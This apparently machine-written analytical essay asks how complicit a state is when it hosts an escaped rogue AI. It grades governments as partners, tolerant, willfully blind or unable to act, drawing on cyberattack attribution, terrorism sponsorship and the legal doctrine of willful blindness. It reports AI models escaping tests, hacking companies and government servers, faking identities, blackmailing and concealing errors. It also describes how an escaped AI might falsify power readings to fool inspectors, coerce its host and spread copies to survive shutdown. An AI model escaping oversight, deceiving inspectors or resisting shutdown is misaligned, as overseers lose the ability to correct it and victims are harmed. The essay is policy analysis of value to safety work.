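# How far a state is complicit in hosting a rogue AI: partnership, tolerance, willful blindness and inability to detect

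## What a rogue AI is and why it would need a host state

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of anyone else entitled to stop it. It runs on physical machines, and those machines are in some state's territory. That state is the host state, whether or not its government knows what the machines are doing. The government may be helping the AI (partnership). It may know about the AI and leave it alone (tolerance), or suspect its presence and avoid finding out (willful blindness). Or it may be unable to detect the AI or to stop it (inability). How much blame the state bears and what other states may do about it depend on which of these is true.

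The term "rogue AI" predates the events it now describes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists rogue AIs as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive racing and accidents inside organizations. It places the danger in the system itself, whose goals might drift, or which might seek power or deceive the people overseeing it. More recent definitions depend on what people can still do about the system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a situation in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), is stricter and reserves "loss of control" for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely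 costly or impossible".

That strict definition is poorly suited to the problem of host states. A government might be able to cut the power to an escaped system in an afternoon but choose not to. Under the strict definition, there might be no loss of control, because control would be easy to regain. Yet the developer and every threatened country would still face a system they could not reach. The broader definition covers this case, because a government that could stop a system but doesn't is not controlling it.

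### Kinds of rogue activity, and which have happened

News coverage in 2026 used the word "rogue" for several kinds of behavior by AI systems. A system may break into someone else's computers, or break out of the closed environment in which its developer tests it. It may escape fully, so that a copy runs on computers the developer does not control. It may also use access that an organization gave it to act against that organization.

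AI models have escaped human control and broken into other computer systems, often in the same incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken free of human control and hacked another company, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

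More cases followed within weeks. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on its trials of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found harmful activity "directed at real people and organizations" (Transformer, *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*). The models had created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code (CBS News, *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, 2026). On the day the institute reported, OpenAI disclosed another break-in, at a real website (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). By the end of September Australia was running a forensic investigation into an OpenAI agent that had read nonpublic files and written files to an internal government server (YAC News, *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government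 Systems Across Three Continents*, 2026).

Whether any of this counts as "rogue" is disputed. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* discusses an article that flatly denies it in the Hugging Face case. But by OpenAI's own account, the models had broken free of human control, and they acted against a company that had not consented, which is rogue activity under the definition used here. The case raises no hard question about a host state, because a break-in is not a full escape. Being the victim of an intrusion, as Hugging Face and Australia were, is different from housing a copy of the AI.

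There is less evidence of AIs acting against an organization from the inside. Mawson reports that Anthropic stress-tested 16 models in simulated settings and found that some "resorted to malicious insider behaviours", including blackmail. OpenAI has disclosed six incidents in which internal models concealed errors, fabricated information, used tools without permission or tried to get around restrictions during testing, as Tech Times UK reported in *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026). These findings come from tests, and an AI that quietly diverts a real organization's resources to its own survival is still hypothetical. But a system already at work inside a cloud company or a ministry could arrange its own hosting without any official deciding to provide it.

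Full escape is the kind that would create a host state in the difficult sense, and no case of it had come to public notice by early December 2026. The absence of reports is weak evidence that none has occurred. On December 3, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do. A developer can inspect a model that runs on its own machines, but it would have much less to inspect if a copy were running elsewhere.

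### The "sovereign agents" report

*Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the most prominent attempt to describe what might come after the break-ins. Ben Hayum wrote it with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, and it drew wide coverage in early November 2026. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent, summarizes its argument.

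The report distinguishes persistent agents from sovereign ones. Both run outside human control, but a persistent agent pursues a fixed task with an end, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep its own model and computers running and revise its own goals. Expanded sovereignty adds the ability to acquire resources, grow a distributed population of copies, coordinate agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. The end point is "proliferation with no kill switch". The report classifies the agents in the summer's incidents, which it says involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as persistent and not sovereign. It predicts that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."

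"Sovereign" here describes the agent and has nothing to do with the powers of a state. An agent that was literally outside human control would be outside the control of every government, including the one whose electricity it uses. Every host would then be unable to stop it, and none could be complicit. An agent in a single data center does not fit this description, because it has a kill switch that the territorial government can order someone to use. An agent could plausibly fit it only when copies run in many places at once, and then it depends on how many governments cooperate. If nineteen countries removed every copy they found, the population would still survive in a twentieth that did not look.

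Hermes lists mostly domestic recommendations. AI companies should test for sovereign agents, lawmakers should require incident reports, and Congress should make those who release such agents liable for the harm. The report also proposes a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, the coalition that fought a computer worm in 2009. None of these measures deals with a foreign government that shelters an agent or fails to notice one.

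An earlier paper with the same main title, *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), uses the name for agents that reach the same condition by a different route. According to the paper, no one can override these agents because of the decentralized infrastructure they run on. Each agent holds its own cryptographic keys, and the network has no central operator who could evict it. But even a decentralized network consists of machines in particular countries. Spreading an agent across them increases the number of host states and makes each state's share of the hosting smaller and easier to miss.

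### What an escaped system would need from a territory

Hosting here means supplying what an escaped system needs to keep running, or leaving it in place. The most useful list of these needs comes from Gruetzemacher, who compiled it to work out what to cut off: data centers, networks, power generation and distribution, production, and autonomous robots. A system operating at global scale would need all five, but some of them are enough on their own for survival at a local or regional scale.

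An AI that only has to persist needs compute, meaning the specialized chips that run large models and the buildings that house them, and a large, steady supply of electricity. It also needs a network connection if it is to do anything outside the building, but it doesn't need factories or robots. A state could supply all of this without any official taking action, through a commercial data center that rents capacity to a paying customer.

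A rogue AI would need money to pay its bills on time. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues study systems that could sustain themselves economically without human involvement, and in early 2026 they still saw technical barriers. According to their overview page, also titled *Self-Sovereign Agent*, the agent would have to acquire online resources to keep itself running and earn enough to copy itself across cloud services. It could then carry on after its original operator had disappeared. There has been one small sign of an AI seeking money on its own. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent in training had apparently begun mining cryptocurrency unprompted, which the team detected on its own servers, according to PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026).

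Finally, an escaped system lasts only as long as nobody shuts down its machines, which technicians, cloud companies, police and regulators can all do. They may fail to act because they have noticed nothing, because someone has paid or deceived them, or because their government has told them to leave it alone. These cases look the same from outside because the machines keep running in all of them.

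This dependence makes the host government especially important. Gruetzemacher sets out increasingly severe measures against a hostile system: monitoring it more closely, denying it compute, shutting down networks, and switching off critical infrastructure, which would do enormous harm to the population. Nearly all of these take place in some state's territory, where that state's government has the authority to order them. If the government refuses, or does not believe there is anything to find, far fewer options remain. Gruetzemacher notes that if a system is entrenched across borders, responding will require either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty.

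### What it could offer a government

The clearest reason a government might have to leave a rogue AI running is its skill at hacking. An article in Just Security describes a class of AI systems able to carry out, from start to finish, operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and a budget of at least a million dollars. Its benchmark is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed in 2015, in which Chinese intelligence took the security clearance files of millions of government employees and contractors. Few governments can mount a campaign on that scale. A government that sheltered a capable rogue AI might get such results for the price of electricity, and could say afterwards that the system had acted on its own.

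A rogue AI could also offer its host scientific and weapons research, money, surveillance of opponents, or a promise to leave the host's own networks alone. That promise would tempt even a government that wanted nothing else from the AI, since moving against the AI might provoke it.

A government that wants AI can rent or download a model without harboring an escaped one. Partnership with a rogue AI makes most sense where the escaped model is much better than anything the government could get lawfully, which points to states under sanctions or far behind in the technology. Those states also tend to have the fewest advanced chips, and so the least capacity to run a large model. Countries with plentiful compute have more capacity but usually less need for the model. Partnership is still possible, but this mismatch suggests that hosting through inattention, in a country with a large commercial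 data center industry, may be at least as likely as a deliberate alliance.

AI risk researchers have suggested that rogue AIs might ally with states, trading such services for protection. Little work has developed this suggestion, and very little covers degrees of involvement short of alliance. Gruetzemacher explicitly sets geopolitics aside. Qu and colleagues ask whether an agent could earn enough to cover its costs, and Hu and Rong study infrastructure that lets no one intervene. Panda's *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (September 2026) considers whether an AI answering to no one might set off a war between nuclear-armed states, a role strategists have traditionally given to a smaller power or a terrorist group. Panda had not seen this possibility discussed elsewhere. In such a crisis, mistaking an unwitting host for a willing one could itself start the fighting.

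Officials making that judgment will therefore find little written for them, and must draw on older cases in which a state turned out to be sheltering something dangerous. The best known is the discovery of Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in 2011. A case involving a rogue AI would begin in much the same way. Investigators would trace the AI to a data center abroad and present their evidence to the government there, which would reply that it knew nothing. Other states would then have to decide whether that was true, and what they may do while they are still unsure.

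## The four positions a state can take toward a rogue AI

Partnership, tolerance, willful blindness and inability differ in what the government knows, what it could do about the AI and what it chooses to do. Inability has two forms, which need separate names because they call for different help. A government that cannot detect the AI needs evidence, while one that has detected it but cannot stop it needs engineers or perhaps soldiers.

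### The decision procedure

Four questions, asked in order, identify the position.

1. Does the government know that the AI is running on its territory? If so, go to question 3.
2. Does it suspect that the AI is there, and has it deliberately avoided checking? If both are true, the position is willful blindness. Otherwise it is inability to detect.
3. Could it stop the AI on its own territory? Note the answer and go on to question 4 either way.
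4. Does it choose to give the AI help, or to take services from it? If so, the position is partnership, even if the government could not stop the AI. If not, the position is tolerance where the government could stop the AI and inability to stop where it could not.

A government that knows of the AI and is busy shutting it down holds none of these positions.

The first question depends on who counts as the government. Byman (2008), in *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, distinguishes a country's recognized leaders from bureaucracies that act without them and from powerful private actors, such as charities and rich individuals. Here "the government" means the officials with authority to order the AI stopped. If an intelligence agency hides the AI from them, the agency is a partner while the leadership is unable to detect the AI. The leadership may also be willfully blind,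 since Byman notes that leaders sometimes choose not to know what their own agencies are doing.

Question 2 classifies some governments as unable to detect the AI, although the label does not quite fit them. One is a government that never suspected anything but would have found the AI if it had taken ordinary care. This carelessness may matter a great deal legally, but the government was not avoiding the truth. Another is a government that suspects it is hosting a rogue AI and is honestly checking, which stays in this category until it finishes the check. Courts apply a stricter test for willful blindness, which considers how strong the suspicion was and what someone did to avoid confirming it.

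In question 3, "could" needs a limit, because almost any government could stop an AI by destroying its own power stations. A reasonable limit is whether the government could stop the AI with losses it would accept to remove another threat of the same size. In question 4, a government that lets a data center keep selling power and space to the AI on ordinary terms is tolerating it. The government becomes a partner when it gives the AI something an ordinary customer could not get, such as protection from inspectors, or uses what the AI produces.

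### An invented case

Inability to detect is the position of a state that hosts a rogue AI without being able to tell. Suppose an escaped model is running in a data center partly owned by a country's energy ministry, behind a shell company that pays its bills on time. The data center is drawing eight megawatts more than its listed customers can account for, but the ministry sees only monthly totals, and a new hall opened in the same quarter, so nobody in the government has noticed the discrepancy.

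An engineer at the site then works out that the load matches no customer's equipment, and writes to the deputy minister that the missing model might be the cause. If the deputy minister orders an audit, the government's position stays the same, because it is checking its suspicion. If the deputy minister cancels an audit that was already due and asks the engineer to put nothing more in writing, the government is willfully blind.

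Next, a security firm working for another tenant sends the ministry logs that identify the model beyond doubt. Nobody in the ministry asked for the logs, but the government now knows about the model. It could cut the power that afternoon but leaves it on, so its position is now tolerance. The position becomes partnership when the model offers the intelligence service passwords to a neighboring country's defense ministry and the service accepts them with the minister's approval.

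If there were no passwords and the model had gained control of the software that balances the national grid, cutting the model's power would black out the capital for weeks. The government would still know about the model but have no acceptable way to remove it, so its position would be inability to stop.

The meter at the data center shows the same reading in all four positions. To tell which one the state has taken, a foreign intelligence service would need to learn about the engineer's letter, the cancelled audit, the logs or the passwords, and most of that evidence is inside the government under suspicion.

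### Healey's scale for cyberattacks

Governments have already faced a similar problem with hackers. Investigators tried to trace attacks to a particular machine and then to whoever was using it, but they rarely succeeded. In *Beyond Attribution*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Healey (2012) argued that policymakers often do not need to identify the attacker to hold a nation responsible for a major attack from its territory. "Who is to blame?" can matter more to them than "who did it?" Healey proposed a ten-step spectrum for grading that responsibility. The right-hand column below matches each step to the nearest position a state can take toward a rogue AI.

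| Healey's grade | What the government does | Nearest position toward a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | None of the four |
| 2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but cannot stop the attack | Inability to stop |
| 3. State-ignored | Knows of the attack and declines to act | Tolerance |
| 4. State-encouraged | Encourages outside attackers as a matter of policy | Partnership if it promises them protection, otherwise tolerance |
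| 5. State-shaped | Gives outside attackers some support | Partnership |
| 6. State-coordinated | Coordinates outside attackers, for example by suggesting details | Partnership |
| 7. State-ordered | Directs outside attackers to act on its behalf | Partnership |
| 8. State-rogue-conducted | Has lost control of members of its own cyber forces, who carry out the attack | Partnership for those members; the leadership may be blind or unable |
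| 9. State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control | None, since an AI under government control is not rogue |
| 10. State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outside attackers together | Partnership, if the AI keeps its independence |

The word "rogue" in the eighth grade refers to disobedient human officials and has nothing to do with AI.

Healey's scale is most useful for describing partnership. That position covers both a government that quietly gives an AI some extra electricity and one that plans operations with it, and the two deserve very different responses. An investigator who has established partnership can use the grades from state-encouraged upward to describe how involved the government is.

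Analysts still use the scale. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) counts an operation as state-backed if it falls anywhere from state-encouraged to state-integrated, so a government that knows of an attack and ignores it is not backing it. That cutoff makes sense for a study of what states do with their hackers, but it would be poorly suited to a rogue AI, which may only need its host government to leave it alone.

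The scale has no grade for a government that does not know about an attack. The two lowest grades describe governments that oppose the attack and cooperate against it, and the third describes one that knows and will not act. An analyst would have to put a willfully blind government either in the second grade, accepting its claim to be cooperative, or in the third, assuming knowledge that nobody can prove. This gap matters less for cyberattacks than it would for an AI that runs quietly for months, because the victim of a cyberattack usually notices and complains.

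### Byman's passive sponsors

Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University and the Brookings Institution, studied governments that help terrorists by doing nothing in *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (2005). Most writing on state sponsorship had dealt with governments that arm and train terrorists, as Iran did with Hizballah in Lebanon. Byman considers a regime guilty of passive support if it "knowingly allows" a group to raise money, recruit or find sanctuary, but does not directly aid it.

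The definition excludes governments that are unaware of significant support for a group within their borders, as Indonesia's was of support for al-Qaeda before 2001. It also excludes governments that fight a group and fail, as Spain's did with Basque separatists, and governments too weak to fight at all, such as Somalia's. But it includes governments that deliberately avoid building the capacity to act.

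In the 2008 paper, Byman defined passive sponsorship as deliberate inaction and divided it into "knowing toleration", "unconcern or ignorance", and "incapacity". Syria knowingly tolerated the fighters who organized on its soil after the US invasion of Iraq. Canada was unconcerned about fundraising by the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan separatist group that it did not regard as a threat. Lebanon's army was too weak to confront Hizballah. The Lebanese example fits the definition badly, because an army that cannot act is not choosing inaction. The concept excluded incapacity in 2005 but included it in 2008, which suggests that "cannot" is hard to separate from "will not" even in cases that scholars know well.

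Byman's contrast between Yemen and Jordan shows why. Terrorist cells operated in both countries, but Jordan's government campaigned fiercely against them, while Yemen's let them act with relative impunity, which allowed it to claim ignorance or incapacity. Byman calls the two cases hard to tell apart. Yemen really did lack control over much of its territory. It also made important arrests, and it recaptured or killed some of the twenty-three jihadists who broke out of one of its jails. But its government had used jihadists against domestic rivals, and it was lenient toward those whose targets were abroad. Counting only cells or only arrests might not have distinguished the two countries.

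Byman judges a regime by the effort it puts into the problem rather than its absolute capacity, because limited capacity is often a policy choice. This test also works well for AI. A poor country that asks for foreign inspectors and gives them access is making more of an effort than a rich one whose regulators have never visited a data center.

Effort alone does not show how complicit a state is, though, because governments neglect their capacity for different reasons. Greece failed for almost three decades to catch a single member of November 17, a small Marxist group that carried out more than 100 attacks and at least 23 murders. Byman argues that Greek governments deliberately kept the security services weak. A military junta had used those services against dissidents until 1974, and many politicians feared a strong police force more than they feared the terrorists.

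Greece knew that November 17 existed, so under the decision procedure its choice to stay weak was a form of tolerance, however understandable the motive. The timing of such a choice matters as much as the lack of capacity. A country that had never built an office to inspect data centers, and had no reason to think it needed one, would be unable to detect an AI. If a country abolished its existing office after hearing that an escaped model might be inside its borders, it would be willfully blind.

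Byman also distinguishes a state's blame from the harm its inaction causes. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda recruited and raised money in Germany with little interference, and the Saudi government did not obstruct Saudi donors who financed it. Byman considers neither state a sponsor, but judges that the inaction of such states mattered at least as much as al-Qaeda's haven in Afghanistan. An AI could likewise gain more from an inattentive country with many chips than from a willing partner with few. Dealing with the AI may therefore be urgent even if its host is innocent.

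Germany and Saudi Arabia may have held different positions. German authorities may not have known how much the activity mattered. The Saudi government had more warning, because American officials had asked it for information about charities linked to al-Qaeda, requests it often failed to answer. Byman reports that the US commission that investigated the attacks found no evidence that the Saudi government or its senior officials had funded the group, and that the commission also noted that American officials often gave the Saudis too little information to act on. The Saudi record falls somewhere between inability and willful blindness, depending on why the requests went unanswered.

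Byman's work has no separate category for deliberate ignorance either. The remark about leaders who choose not to know what their agencies do describes it, but "unconcern or ignorance" covers both governments that are simply unaware and those that avoid finding out. Byman's proposed remedy partly makes up for this. In a talk that the Wilson Center's *Turning a Blind Eye* summarizes, he called for a new legal consensus that would make governments responsible for knowing what happens on their territory.

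Willful blindness deserves a separate category for rogue AI because it would take little effort and be easy to defend. Once a government knows about the AI, it must either act or be seen to tolerate it, so an official who wants neither has good reason to stay ignorant. Commercial confidentiality and privacy law already discourage officials from asking what data center tenants run, and a government that decided not to look would be acting as most governments already do.

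### What the human cases lack

Healey and Byman wrote about human hackers and terrorists. A rogue AI could do some things to its host that those groups could not, or could do only in part.

The first is deception. Terrorists also lie to governments, but they seldom control the instruments a government would use to find them out. An AI with access to a data center's management software could alter the power readings and customer records that an inspector relies on. The government might then investigate in good faith, receive a false all-clear and report it abroad. Under the procedure, it would count as unable to detect the AI. To other states, however, the inquiry would look like a sham, especially if they had better evidence. Before concluding that the government lied, they would need to know whether it had checked the building with instruments the AI could not reach, such as a separate meter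 on the incoming power line.

Coercion does have human precedents. According to Byman, Saudi Arabia paid protection money to Palestinian groups that threatened to kill members of the regime. The royal family has also been accused of paying bin Laden to spare the kingdom, but Byman finds that most people who make this accusation offer almost no specific evidence. A government that pays under threat is both a victim and a supporter, so question 4 is whether it *chooses* to help. Its position is partnership if it could withstand the threat, and inability to stop if refusing would cause its hospitals or water supply to collapse.

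An AI already inside a country's networks could threaten many such services at once. It might also be able to read the government's messages, so officials could not safely tell anyone abroad that they were acting under duress. Other states would see a government supplying the AI and refusing to discuss it, as a willing partner would.

Penetration of the security services also has a partial precedent in Yemen, where members of the main counterterrorism force apparently helped with the jailbreak. Byman describes that force as penetrated by jihadists. According to Brookings commentary from the same period, some terrorist groups had "captured" at least part of the state apparatus for their own ends. In Yemen, though, some officers knew what they were doing, and investigators could look for them. An AI working inside a ministry's computer systems could discard the warnings, reroute the inspectors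 and approve the contracts without any official knowing. Under the procedure, the state's position would still be inability to detect, because the positions depend on what the responsible people know and choose.

The last difference is that an AI can run as copies in several states. Al-Qaeda also worked in many countries, but its people in Germany could not simply replace its donors in Saudi Arabia. Copies of a model are interchangeable and can work together. Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that agents at a single company built their own network and reached the internet. Each host state must be judged separately, because one may be a partner while another is unable to detect anything. This is why question 3 covers only the copy on the government's own territory.

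A government also has a better excuse for tolerating a rogue AI when the AI has copies elsewhere. It might argue that removing the copy on its territory would achieve little and invite retaliation from the others. Even if it sincerely believes this, it is still tolerating the AI, because it knows about the copy and could remove it. Copies can also move, so a host that truthfully denies having one on the day of an inspection might have had one a week earlier.

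### How a state changes position

A finding about a state's position needs a date because the position can change. The quickest changes come from new information. A government that could not detect the AI may learn of it from a journalist, a defector or another state's formal notice, and from then on questions 3 and 4 apply to it. Governments also change position when events alter their reasons for inaction. The Wilson Center's summary lists Byman's three reasons why governments put up with terrorists: domestic sympathy for the cause, a belief that the group threatens others more than it threatens them, and few consequences for doing nothing.

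This can take a lot of pressure, as it did in Saudi Arabia. American demands after September 2001 made the kingdom more cooperative, but it began to invest in stopping terrorist fundraising only after al-Qaeda attacked it in May 2003. By 2008, according to Byman, the regime regularly arrested or killed terrorists plotting from its soil but was less aggressive about support for operations abroad. Byman (2016) told Congress in *The U.S.-Saudi Arabia Counterterrorism Relationship* that the Saudi government was a close counterterrorism partner of the United States, but also called the kingdom a paradox. An AI that promised never to harm its host, and kept that promise, would not give the host the kind of shock that changed Saudi policy.

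The United States went through a similar change over Irish republican terrorism. For part of the 1970s, the FBI ignored fundraising and arms buying for the Provisional IRA, which may have obtained 80 percent of its weapons from America until Libya began supplying it in the late 1980s. The group posed no direct threat to Americans, and Irish-American voters had influence in Congress. British pressure and revulsion at IRA attacks led to arrests in the early 1980s, and a 1986 treaty made extradition easier. Byman writes that large-scale arms buying had collapsed by the mid-1980s. A friendly democracy with capable police had tolerated the traffic for years, so an ally's good reputation is weak evidence about its position toward an AI.

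States can also move from tolerance to inability. Syria took in jihadists returning from Iraq, placed them under a Palestinian group it had long worked with and sent them on to Lebanon. In November 2006 the fighters broke away under a new name, Fatah al-Islam, and Byman judges that from then on the group is more accurately described as hostile to Syria than as its pawn. Pakistan's government let a religious party, the JUI-F, handle much of the support for the Taliban, and the party grew strong enough that the government had to treat it as a partner.

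A rogue AI might escape its host's control in the same way, and probably faster. A government that leaves it running for its hacking skills gives it months to copy itself abroad, earn money and get into the systems officials would need to shut it down. When the government later wants the AI gone, it may truthfully say that it can no longer stop it, but it was a partner during the months when it could still have cut the power.

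## What it means for a state to know, or to avoid knowing

It is hard to judge whether a person knew a fact or avoided learning it, and harder still to judge this of a government. Courts have long had to make such judgments, because many crimes require that the defendant acted knowingly, and defendants who suspected the truth have often deliberately avoided confirming it.

### The test for one person

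The US Supreme Court set out the standard American test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the French company SEB held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one locally that had no US patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its fryer in the US, but did not tell him the design was copied. He did not find SEB's patent and wrote a favorable opinion.

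The Court decided that Pentalpha was liable only if it knew it was encouraging infringement, and that willful blindness would satisfy this requirement. A willfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha's president, a named inventor on many US patents, met both conditions. The justices could think of no reason he had for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to be able to claim ignorance later.

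The Court used the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes, to distinguish willful blindness from two lesser faults, recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent person should have known of it but did not. In the earlier example of the engineer who reported an unexplained power load, a deputy minister who carelessly left the letter unread would be negligent. One who read it, saw the risk and turned to other work would be reckless. One who thought the model was probably there and cancelled the audit would be willfully blind. Some legal rules treat people as knowing what they should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, but a negligent official has not tried to avoid knowing.

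A lower court had applied a looser test to Pentalpha, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk falls short of a high probability, and because a company can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant. The difference would matter a great deal in a dispute between states. Almost any government with a large data center industry knows of some risk that it is hosting a rogue AI, so most governments that had not made inspection a priority would be at fault under the looser test.

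Philosophers disagree with the Court about how strong the suspicion must be. In *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994), Husak and Callender imagine a stranger who pays two tourists to carry a suitcase each and assures them that one suitcase is empty. Neither tourist thinks it highly probable that their own suitcase contains drugs. With three tourists and two empty suitcases, each can believe that theirs is probably harmless. Yet a tourist who asks no questions seems willfully ignorant in both cases.

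States could be in the same position. Suppose the evidence places an escaped model in one of three countries, with equal odds for each. If all three governments cancel their inspections to avoid finding it, all three have avoided learning the truth, although none believed it was probably the host. This is a good reason for the decision procedure to require only that a government suspects the AI is there, even if it doesn't consider this highly probable. The suspicion must still rest on evidence, or every government would have to investigate every rumor.

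The Model Penal Code instead widens the definition of knowledge to cover anyone aware of a high probability that a fact exists, unless that person actually believes it does not. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, considers this both too narrow and too wide. The definition misses a courier who puts the chance that he is carrying drugs at 30 or 40 percent and deliberately does not look, but it covers one who puts the chance at 60 percent and has no feasible way to check. A government that strongly suspects it is hosting a rogue AI but has no technical means of inspecting its data centers is like the second courier, because neither has avoided finding out.

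Scholars and courts also disagree about whether willful ignorance requires a particular motive. Husak and Callender count someone as willfully ignorant only if they want to preserve a defense against blame, and some American appeals courts agree. Others, including the Ninth Circuit, do not require this motive, and Sarch sides with them. A government might avoid looking for a rogue AI because it fears provoking the AI or scaring off the data center industry. Requiring a wish for deniability would excuse the government in both cases, although its motive would make no difference to the AI or its victims. Motive is more useful for deciding how much to blame a government than for deciding whether it was willfully blind.

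### Whether willful blindness is as bad as knowledge

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that willfully blind people are as blameworthy as those who know. Husak and Callender call this the "equal culpability" thesis. In the leading case, *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment and said a stranger had paid him $100 to drive it. The court allowed the jury to convict him even if he did not know about the drugs, as long as his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth.

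In Sarch's opening example, which is closer to a state's situation, the chief executive of a car company suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. He turns down an internal investigation, spends the money on a new headquarters, and orders his advisers never to mention the matter again and to stay away from any engineers who might know. Sarch points out that if ignorance always excused people, they would have an incentive to commit crimes without finding out what they were doing. This is a good reason to penalize willful blindness, but it does not show that the executive is as blameworthy as one who knew.

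Yaffe (2018) gives an argument for that stronger claim. On this view, knowledge makes an act worse because it shows how little weight the person gives to other people's interests. In Yaffe's formal model, someone who fails to inquire shows exactly the same disregard as someone who knowingly commits the crime. Sarch defends a more limited thesis. He argues that if two people do the same thing in the same circumstances, one knowing the crucial fact and the other willfully ignorant of it, they are equally culpable only in some cases.

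Husak and Callender doubt that any general thesis will hold, because nobody has an adequate theory for measuring degrees of blame. They note that only people with limited roles in a crime can realistically stay ignorant of it, such as a drug courier who avoids learning what is in the suitcase. Similarly, a government that houses an AI can be willfully blind to it, but one that helps plan the AI's operations knows it is there.

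They also deny that willful blindness is a kind of knowledge. Two people might have identical evidence that a gem is a diamond. One has no way to test it, while the other has a ruby that would settle the question but deliberately doesn't use it. The second knows no more than the first. An attempted murderer may be as wicked as a successful one but has not committed murder. Likewise, a willfully blind person may be as blameworthy as one who knows, but punishing them under a law that requires knowledge violates the principle that courts may punish only what the law forbids.

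Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*, made the same objection: "Willful blindness is not knowledge." But he added that the facts used to prove willful blindness are often evidence of actual knowledge. A minister may cancel a particular audit because they already know what it would find.

Another objection is that ignorance is sometimes a proper choice. Criminal defense lawyers rarely ask clients whether they did it, and Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, describes how they frame questions narrowly to preserve deniability. Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, argues that a defense lawyer who suspects a client of perjury, or a pain doctor who suspects a patient of lying, may be justified in not finding out. On her account, chosen ignorance is culpable only when the choice is unjustified. A data protection office could similarly justify not reading cloud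 customers' files, since people would have little reason to trust an office that did. But this would not justify a government in leaving every office without the power to look.

Sarch's pairing suggests that a willfully blind government should be blamed by comparison with one that is identical except that it knows about the AI. If the knowing government could stop the AI and did not, it would be tolerating the AI. Willful blindness can therefore be as bad as tolerance, but it is not grounds for treating a government as a partner, because a blind government has not knowingly helped the AI or used its services. If neither government could have stopped the AI, the blind one is mainly to blame for failing to warn others and ask for help.

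### How an organization avoids knowing

The car executive could keep himself ignorant with a few orders. In a ministry with thousands of employees, some will notice things, so its leaders stay ignorant only if that information does not reach them, which they can arrange without telling anyone to lie.

The simplest way for a state to avoid knowing that it hosts a rogue AI is to give nobody the job of looking for one. If the energy regulator meters data centers, the telecoms regulator licenses their networks and the tax office registers their tenants, each can do its work properly without asking what the computers are running. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer, 2022) describes research on HIV clinics that divided up their knowledge so that outsiders could not see the whole picture. Dividing knowledge among agencies can keep a minister from seeing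 the whole picture in the same way.

Officials can also avoid knowing about a problem by closing the file on it. For example, an inspector records a discrepancy in a data center's power use, a supervisor marks it as a billing error, and the next inspector starts with a clean record. If the supervisor had no evidence of a billing error, they have replaced an open question with a false answer. Verbal reporting works differently, because the minister may learn a good deal and still be able to deny it. An aide who mentions over lunch that there is "something odd" at a site has passed on the suspicion without leaving a record for investigators.

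Inquiries can also stop at a certain rank. For example, investigators might question the night staff and the site manager but not the deputy minister who approved the tenant. Their report may be accurate about everyone they questioned but leave out the official whose knowledge mattered.

These methods often take continued effort, because warnings keep coming. Essén and Alvesson (2026), in *Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work*, studied how managers at the Karolinska medical institute and hospital in Sweden handled warnings about Paolo Macchiarini, a star surgeon who replaced patients' windpipes with plastic tubes. The institution recruited him in 2010. Over the next five years, a growing group of critics warned of scientific and clinical malpractice, and their warnings reached managers at five levels. The managers publicly supported him until 2016, when the institution fired him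 after critical reports in *Vanity Fair* and on Swedish television.

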